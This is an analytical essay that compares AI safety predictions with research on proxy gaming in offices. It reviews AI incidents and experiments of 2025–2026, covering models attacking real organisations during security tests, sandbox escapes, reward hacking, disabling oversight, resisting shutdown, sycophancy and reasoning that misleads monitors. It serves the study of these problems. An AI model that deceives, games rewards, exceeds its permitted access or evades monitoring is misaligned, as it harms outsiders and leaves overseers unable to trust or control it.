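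This is strong evidence that gaming increases with pressure, but opportunity mattered too. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have had to alter two different tests. Jacob and Levitt proposed having outsiders or teachers from another school supervise the tests. They also calculated that the extra cheating could have raised the city's average reading level by only about a hundredth of a school year, so it can't explain the improvement in Chicago's scores. That improvement may have come partly from real learning and partly from teaching to the test.

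Pressure to meet targets can also produce real improvements. In *Naming & Shaming*, Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) treat England and Wales as a natural experiment, because after 2001 the countries differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that missed their waiting-list targets. England imposed harsher consequences. According to Bevan and Hood's figures, it had almost no year-long waits, while these were still common in Wales. Manipulated waiting lists may explain some of that difference, but Propper and colleagues' results suggest that much of it was genuine.

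Managers under pressure don't always push a measure as far as it will go. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and they tried to meet that figure without exceeding it. Bevan and Hood recognised this behaviour from research on the Soviet economy. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a wise factory director, according to the economist Alec Nove, "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Bostrom's paperclip maker would not hold back its output in this way. Nove's work from 1958 is therefore a better guide to how a manager will respond to a fixed threshold than a theory about maximisers.

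### Proxies in software

Kroll and colleagues describe an American health-care program that used cost as a proxy for illness, and that nobody gamed. Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and two colleagues published a study of it in 2019, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader. The sample covered 100,009 patient-years, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. The program gave each patient a risk score, which was a prediction of future costs. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for extra care, while those between the 55th and 96th percentiles needed a doctor's recommendation.

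The program predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Racial Bias Infected a Major Health-Care Algorithm*. Black patients made up 17.7% of the automatic candidates, a share that Obermeyer's team calculated would have been 46.5% without the bias.

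When the team approached the manufacturer, the company confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they had the program predict a combination of costs and active chronic conditions instead of costs alone, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. That figure describes the program's scores, and patients' health may have improved by more or less. Predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have helped, because the program was already good at that.

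This case fits Amodei and colleagues' idea of a badly chosen objective, but not Goodhart's law, because cost, like average income in Robodebt, was a poor proxy from the start. Predicting whom the program would harm also required knowing that Black patients in the United States receive less treatment for the same illnesses.

Social media companies use engagement as a proxy for what users want to see, ranking posts by how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger over them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this proxy with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets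 in random order. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| What users rated | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| How the tweet made them feel about the other side | −0.17 |
| Whether they wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
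| Whether they wanted to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, an average tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the newest tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. So the proxy went up while users got political tweets they wanted less, although they liked the algorithm's choices slightly better across all subjects.

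Milli and colleagues also simulated a remedy by choosing the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from that user's 20 or so. The chosen tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. What people say they want can therefore be a poor guide to what would be good for political debate. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced the hostility without showing users more of their own side.

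The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. But two later studies had similar results. Northwestern University (2026) reports that researchers randomly gave 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky one of three feeds for eight weeks. A chronological feed and one designed to be more diverse contained less contentious material than a feed ranked by engagement, and people still enjoyed using them. Stanford University (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the user's "For You" feed than those that matched. It is less clear whether such feeds change people's politics. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months and found no significant effect on polarisation.

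Researchers also disagree about why engagement is a bad proxy. Milli and colleagues suspect that ranking exploits automatic reactions that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents an economic model in which ideologically extreme users like and share much more than moderates, so the algorithm gives their tastes more weight. A company should ask its users what they value if the first explanation is right, but giving less weight to the most active users might do more good if the second is right.

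### Whose ideas led to the findings

Bevan was a professor of management science and Hood a professor of government when they wrote their paper. They explained their findings using Goodhart's law, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and research on Soviet planning. Jacob and Levitt also started from Holmstrom and Milgrom, while Gruber and colleagues took their method from research on taxes. Jacob and Levitt's Chicago study came out 12 years before Bostrom's book, and Bevan and Hood's paper came out eight years before it.

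The more recent study of the health-care program also has roots in economics and management. *Science* published it under the heading "Economics". In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argued more generally that mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than other kinds. Their title echoes Steven Kerr's 1975 article on rewards.

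Safety terms describe most of these results accurately, but the researchers didn't need them. A sceptic could fairly say that a health economist who had never heard of superintelligence would have been at no disadvantage.

The Twitter audit is the best candidate for an exception. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for it, and most of the researchers worked at the university. The audit also deals with a standard problem in alignment, which is how to work out what people want when their behaviour is misleading. However, Milli and colleagues took their main hypotheses from the psychologist William Brady and his colleagues, who had suggested that ranking algorithms exploit people's attraction to emotional and moralised posts. The contrast between what people choose and what they say they want comes from economics.

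Another team, led by Paul Bouchaud, audited Twitter at about the same time and also found that the algorithm favoured emotional tweets, so people would probably have learned this without the safety group's money. Milli and colleagues' main addition was to ask users which tweets they wanted and simulate a feed based on the answers. This part of the audit, the closest to alignment research, showed both users' dissatisfaction with political tweets and the drawback of the obvious remedy. The safety field deserves some credit for that, though none of it required a theory of superintelligence.

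A prediction that the older theories don't make would strengthen the case for the safety literature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model makes one: a target that helps at first will do harm once spare capacity runs out. Gruber and colleagues' data allow a partial test. The four-hour target reduced deaths among emergency patients by about as much when the wards were crowded as when they were not. But the model predicts that the harm will fall on whatever has no target, which here could mean the patients already on those wards. Researchers could use the same hospital records to check whether more of them died when the emergency department was rushing to meet its target.

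## Experiments and incidents with current AI models

Nobody has yet checked those hospital records, but safety researchers made other predictions that are easier to test. They described how very capable AI systems would misbehave, years before anyone had built a system that could misbehave in those ways. Two of these predictions go back at least to 2008, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early argument for instrumental convergence. The table sets four predictions beside later observations. The first three observations come from experiments that *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed sceptically, and the fourth comes from incidents in 2026.

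| Prediction | Early source | Later observation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system will hack its reward | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong chess program |
| It will resist shutdown | Omohundro, 2008; Bostrom, 2014 | Some models overwrote a shutdown command while working through maths problems |
| It will deceive its overseers | Bostrom, 2014 | A model that traded on an insider tip sometimes hid this from its manager |
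| It will seek access and resources beyond its task | Omohundro, 2008; Bostrom, 2014 | Models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests |

Omohundro and Bostrom were thinking of machines far more capable than the ones that later behaved this way. That counts in favour of applying ideas about superintelligence to today's systems, although it doesn't show whether much stronger systems would bring new dangers. But it is generous to count these as successful predictions, because neither of them said when the behaviour would appear, how often, or in what kind of work. A list of possible harmful behaviours will also look accurate if researchers set up an experiment to produce each one.

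### Lessons from a chimp

In the 1970s the psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Other researchers had reported remarkable successes with apes, such as when a chimp signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Terrace recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. The field collapsed soon after he published these findings.

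Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, has repeated these mistakes. They say it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, uses vague theories, and often describes models as if they had human motives. For example, people often cite GPT-4 hiring a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA and lying to him that it was blind, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing.

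In another experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers warned governments that models might hide their abilities, but the result is what one would expect from a model that follows instructions. The shutdown experiments have a similar weakness, because they gave models conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. If a model were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, nobody would take its wavering between them as evidence that it threatens humanity.

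The chess result mostly holds up despite the critics' objections. They say the experimenters counted some merely unexpected moves as hacking, but accept that o3 often tried to alter the board. The rate for another model, DeepSeek R1, was only 8%.

These are good objections to claims about what models want, but they matter less to someone deciding whether to put a model in charge of a task. In one experiment, models told to pursue a goal at all costs sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. They may only have been following the instruction, but in real use the oversight would still be gone. Offices often give conflicting instructions, as the Home Office did when it asked caseworkers for both speed and quality. It is therefore useful to know which instruction a model will drop, and we can find that out without a theory of self-preservation.

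### Break-ins during security tests

Summerfield and colleagues worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A year after their paper appeared, the institute was dealing with a case that nobody had staged.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes AI agents taking action against real people or organisations during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated computer network. The institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took such action in ten runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't happen in any of the 44 runs with the other five models.

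In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program and created fake identities to press the program's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The institute found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

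AI companies had similar trouble that summer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. Anthropic had by then found three incidents of its own, and it later found a fourth. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes them as follows:

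- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way it had looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
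- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether it was on the real internet and wrongly decided that it was on a replica. It broke into other people's accounts, then realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about one time in 20.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 lost contact with its target and tried eight times to abandon the task. It couldn't, and went on to break into unrelated systems.

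The search for cryptocurrency is a small but exact example of instrumental convergence. The incidents match the prediction about deception less closely, because Mythos 5 deceived outsiders, whereas Bostrom worried about an AI that deceives the people in charge of it. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything from its own staff and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In AISI's tests, no agent tried to break into the institute's other systems. So the incidents support the idea that an ordinary goal can lead to harmful sub-goals, but offer much less support for the idea of an AI with a secret goal of its own.

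### A bad model or a badly run test?

The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The same events also support a second explanation, that the fault lies in how the models behave when given the opportunity.

| Fact | Institutional reading | Safety reading |
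|---|---|---|
| The models could reach real computers | AISI allowed it on purpose, and a misconfiguration allowed it in Anthropic's tests | A well-aligned model wouldn't attack strangers because it can |
| Some exercises seemed to have no permitted solution | Nobody had checked that the task was set up properly | The model should have given up |
| AISI noticed only after up to three days | It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran | A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor |
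| The models often said that their targets were simulated | Testers had placed them in a simulation | The models ignored evidence that the targets were real |

AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary. Anthropic's exercises came from an outside partner, and their prompts wrongly said that there was no internet access, which TechSpot attributed to a misunderstanding. An engineer who knew the system safety literature would recognise these mistakes. AISI trusted the record of weaker models, much as Boeing trusted the tanker's record when it built the 737 MAX.

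Poor test design can't be the whole explanation, because the seven models had much the same freedom in AISI's tests and behaved differently. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 3% and the others in none. This doesn't prove that the others were better aligned, since a weaker model may fail to start an attack. Test design still mattered, because Mythos 5 wouldn't have harmed anyone if the testers had cut off internet access. Each explanation describes something that was necessary for the incidents to happen.

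The two readings differ most on the last row of the table. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. Its first response to AISI's incident also focused on testing, calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By September, Anthropic instead blamed its own incidents on recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It also regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. This reversal is more credible because a company would normally rather blame the testing than its product.

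Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. This is less convincing evidence of bias than it looks, because the missing context included the reasons to suspect a simulation. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 such exercises are simulated, and a model sees something 100 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. The chance that the internet is real is still only about 9%, so an unbiased model could reasonably conclude that it was in a simulation.

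UK AISI's researchers ran a better test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces it, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack on the maintainer and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that he was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer.

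After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section saying not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that this would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

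The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Summerfield and colleagues distrust such language, but the researchers give it a meaning that others can check. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, such as inferring that he must be an AI because his project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that he was simulated. These errors all favoured finishing the task, which is a pattern in the models' output whether or not the models have anything like a motive. The experiment also has the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, since the researchers changed only the information in the summary.

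This pattern can mislead anyone who supervises AI by reading its reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor of that kind on the records of three of its incidents. The monitor caught two but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that Anthropic built to block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

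Nobody used the safety literature to forecast these incidents, although the organisations involved knew it as well as anyone. Its general warning had been available for years, but the people best placed to act on it still left internet access open. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. AISI said the kind of deception it saw had until recently been "largely theoretical".

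### Newer models and suspected tests

Both organisations then built simulations to see how common the behaviour was. In Anthropic's main test, the model could solve the exercise only by going outside the permitted targets, and an AI auditor invented the rest of the simulated world as the model explored it. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code. Another test measured attempts to get out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during ordinary programming work. Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. The table lists each company's models from older to newer.

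| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Sandbox escape attempt (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | not tested | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | not tested | 7% |
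| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | not tested | 32% |

The rates rise with each OpenAI model and fall sharply in the Anthropic models after Mythos 5, so the assumption that misbehaviour always grows with ability would have held for OpenAI but not for Anthropic. Mythos 5 also wasn't the worst model on every measure. Anthropic describes it as the model most likely to try to leave a sandbox, but the older Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70% of runs.

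The percentages depend heavily on the test. Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of Anthropic's runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and its auditor was trying to provoke them. Even AISI's simulations may overstate how often models misbehave. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulations but took unsanctioned action of any kind in only 21% of the real runs. The simulated scenarios all began with a record of failed attempts, which may have pushed models towards more extreme methods. Neither set of figures shows how often a model would do such things in ordinary work.

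It is also hard to tell restraint from inability. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack in AISI's test, their written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. The other five models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the scope of the exercise. GPT-5.5's 0% may therefore reflect a lack of skill, in which case a more capable model with the same tendencies would score higher.

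Models also often suspect that they are in a test, which can bias results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no harm, which makes it look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. A model may also behave well because it realises somebody is checking its alignment, which makes it look better than it is. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a check in only 2% of runs, while the newer, better-behaved Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real.

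The attacks on the maintainer and on Anthropic's victims answer part of this objection, because researchers did not stage them. No researcher had invented the maintainer or planned for Mythos 5 to find him. But the models were still in a test, and they had been told to hack something. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents show that models will do such things to real people, but not how often they would do so in, say, a benefits office.

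Anthropic's simulation of the OpenAI incident provides the best evidence for a prediction specific to the safety literature, that a system that learns to cheat on small tasks may become more willing to cross other boundaries. The exercise had no honest solution, but a model could solve it by attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of the eight released models that Anthropic tried did so, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This result may not hold more widely. Neither Goodhart's law nor Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies the prediction. It would be worth studying whether office staff who learn to fiddle one target also become readier to break other rules.

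### Teams of agents

In the experiments so far, one model worked alone. But developers now divide work among many AI agents, much as offices divide it among many people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects safety.

In their main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program can meet both targets. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which would raise the average cost to at least $1,445. Within the $1,000 limit, a program could treat only 14, half of those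 who needed it. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget, much as the asylum offices had to choose between sound and fast decisions.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models they tried, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With two other models the gap was about 35 points, and with the remaining two it was 5 or less. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of the single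 agent, or even from the team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they discovered its failures less often. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Across all the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than an ordinary team. After the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points.

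This evidence is good but has two weaknesses. An AI model labelled the agents' behaviour after seeing each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although its instructions required a quotation for every label. In the news experiment, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The attempted remedies are the part of the study most relevant to a manager:

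- Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
- Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system was ineffective in the sepsis experiment, and so was requiring agents to report concerns to the project manager.
- A group chat helped some of the more capable models in that experiment but was unreliable overall.
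- Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's work, usually helped.
- The most reliable method combined a safety lead with a document, written by the project manager at the start, that set out what safety required.

The document seems to have worked differently from the lead. It didn't increase testing, but it made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the job. The researchers also tested single agents with an extra safety reminder, to check that the successful teams weren't merely benefiting from more talk about safety.

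These agents shared a goal, but in many real settings each agent would act for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving everybody with a team in which each person had a separate agent. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the teams did worse in every setting. In the setting where researchers had to share a limited computing budget, for example, teams of Anthropic's Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Large teams often stalled. As teams of another model, Sonnet 5, grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

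One setting closely resembles a public office. Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and an agent can fit one in only by moving somebody's routine appointment and finding that person a new one. Many patients missed their deadlines because the agents chose an easier option. Sonnet 5's agents put them on a waiting list, gave them self-care advice or sent them to the emergency department, while Opus 5's agents tended to book them for a later day. These failures often happened even though an agent had enough information. In the scenarios where the facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent had every relevant fact for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5's team failed.

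Plain instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's team from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, though the coordinator might also have improved with the same guidance. The instructions were not to pass an urgent patient off to an alternative, to act on information even if it came from a relative, and to finish the booking before the call ended. Opus 5's agents also did better in the clinic when they couldn't message one another and had only the calendar and shared patient notes.

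Group orders for food or travel needed a different remedy. Agents often completed the purchase before reading a message from another person's agent, and letting only a lead agent complete it made little difference. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders in which Opus 5's team had ignored a person's request. The team honoured the request 47% of the time with a lead and 46% of the time with no change. When the software blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, the figure rose to 73%. Without the unchanged reruns, the lead would have seemed to fix nearly half the failures.

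Neither study depends on a theory of superintelligence. Srinivasan and colleagues draw on social psychology and the study of organisations to explain what went wrong in the sepsis teams. They trace diffusion of responsibility to experiments that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, on why bystanders in a group are slower to help in an emergency. They also cite Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and an economic review of why organisations fail. Paliskara and colleagues build mainly on research into cooperation and systems of many software agents, some of it more than 20 years old. The question of whether good behaviour in a single model carries over to a team came from alignment research. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported both projects.

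So in this case, ideas from human organisations were useful for AI. Experiments on AI could also teach us about human organisations, because teams of agents are much easier to experiment on than offices. The sepsis experiment suggests that the Dutch tax office, whose risk signals were uncoordinated, would have achieved little by telling every division to take responsibility, and might have achieved more by giving one official the power to correct any division's entries. But the agents were copies of one model and had no careers to protect. A human safety lead has to correct colleagues who may resent it, and answers to managers who may prefer not to hear about the errors.

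## Whether remedies from AI safety work in present systems

Naming a safety lead helped teams of AI agents, but this remedy comes from human organisations. Of the remedies that safety researchers developed for AI, learning from human feedback has had the most practical success. It is now a standard way to train chatbots.

### Learning from human feedback

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as scrambling an egg. They cited Bostrom's book and the 2016 list of accident problems, and thought that telling AI systems what people really want would be a significant step towards addressing such concerns. Their method works like this:

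1. An AI system attempts a task, such as moving a simulated robot.
2. A person watches two clips of the attempts, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
4. The AI system practises getting high scores from the reward model while people go on comparing new clips.

If one clip scores a point more than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time (e/(e + 1)). People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of their time. Other researchers had already tried the basic approach on simpler tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Their main contribution was to reduce the amount of human feedback enough to make the approach practical for complex tasks.

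OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word on web pages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors preferred the retrained model to the original 85% of the time, and also preferred a retrained model less than a hundredth of the original's size. Retraining did not reduce bias, but it cut how often the models made things up from 41% to 21% when an answer was supposed to come only from a text the user supplied.

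InstructGPT is good evidence that work motivated partly by fear of superintelligence can improve ordinary products. But its training method doesn't help with most of the failures in offices. Robodebt had no model to train, and the Home Office can't adjust its caseworkers' brains the way training adjusts a model's weights. The method also relies on proxies of its own, because the reward model stands in for the contractors' preferences, which in turn stand in for everybody else's. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

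### Flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour flattery because people often like to hear that they are right. The company believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

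In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. A model might start by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief in 20% of its answers, with a reward model that scores every agreeing answer one point above every correction. Their idealised version of training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β, where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The model would agree 40% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 3. If corrections scored one point higher instead, training at β = 1 would cut agreement to about 8%.

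Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They wrote users' mistakes into factual questions and, for each question, used the reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Optimisation that makes a model more honest on most questions can therefore still make it less honest on a large minority.

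They propose subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of one point would hold agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in flattery while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested whether it preserves the other benefits of training. Developers would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief.

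Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that flattery gets worse when the person who asks a question also rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings came from the users who had asked the questions, so the GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture, though OpenAI had made several changes at once. A benefits office that judged its advisers by claimants' satisfaction would run the same risk. An adviser who wrongly tells a claimant they needn't report a new job may get a better rating than one who answers correctly.

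OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead because users had responded well. It now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good. That change required the company to let people with doubts overrule the figures, but it did not require any advance in alignment. The veterans' agency should have done the same.

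### People who check software

AI safety researchers and legislators both want people to supervise automated systems. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on how governments should do this. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the computer proposes.

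Green found that even officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly reject a program's advice to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. A later study by Stevenson and Doleac, described in Walter (2023), found that if the judges had followed the advice, far fewer people would have gone to jail, with no loss of public safety. But supervision can work, since child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their program's errors.

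When errors are rare, a reviewer must be quite good at telling wrong decisions from right ones to reduce the number of errors. If a program makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong, a reviewer who overturns 30% of the wrong decisions and 3% of the right ones will correct 150 errors and create 285 new ones, raising the total from 500 to 635. To reduce the total, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

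*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment on this question from the European Commission's research centre. In it, 528 people acted as applicants by adding up numbers and playing a game that tested whether they repaid trust. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose between pairs of applicants, and were paid according to how well a chosen applicant had done. Some chose alone. Others had advice from a "generic" AI system that took account of gender and nationality, or from a "fair" one that ignored both. The researchers told them which kind they had and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

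The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and their supervision didn't prevent the generic one from causing discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, whatever the advice.

The professionals followed the advice in about 55% of cases, when tossing a coin would have matched it about half the time, so blind obedience doesn't explain these results. EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that they largely ignored the advice. They rejected good advice that conflicted with their own preferences, but some of the bad advice still influenced them. They weren't officials deciding real cases, and a few euros is a weak incentive. Even so, the experiment is a problem for the idea of scalable oversight, which treats human judgement as the standard and its scarcity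 as the difficulty. Giving the professionals more time per applicant would not have removed their preference for their compatriots.

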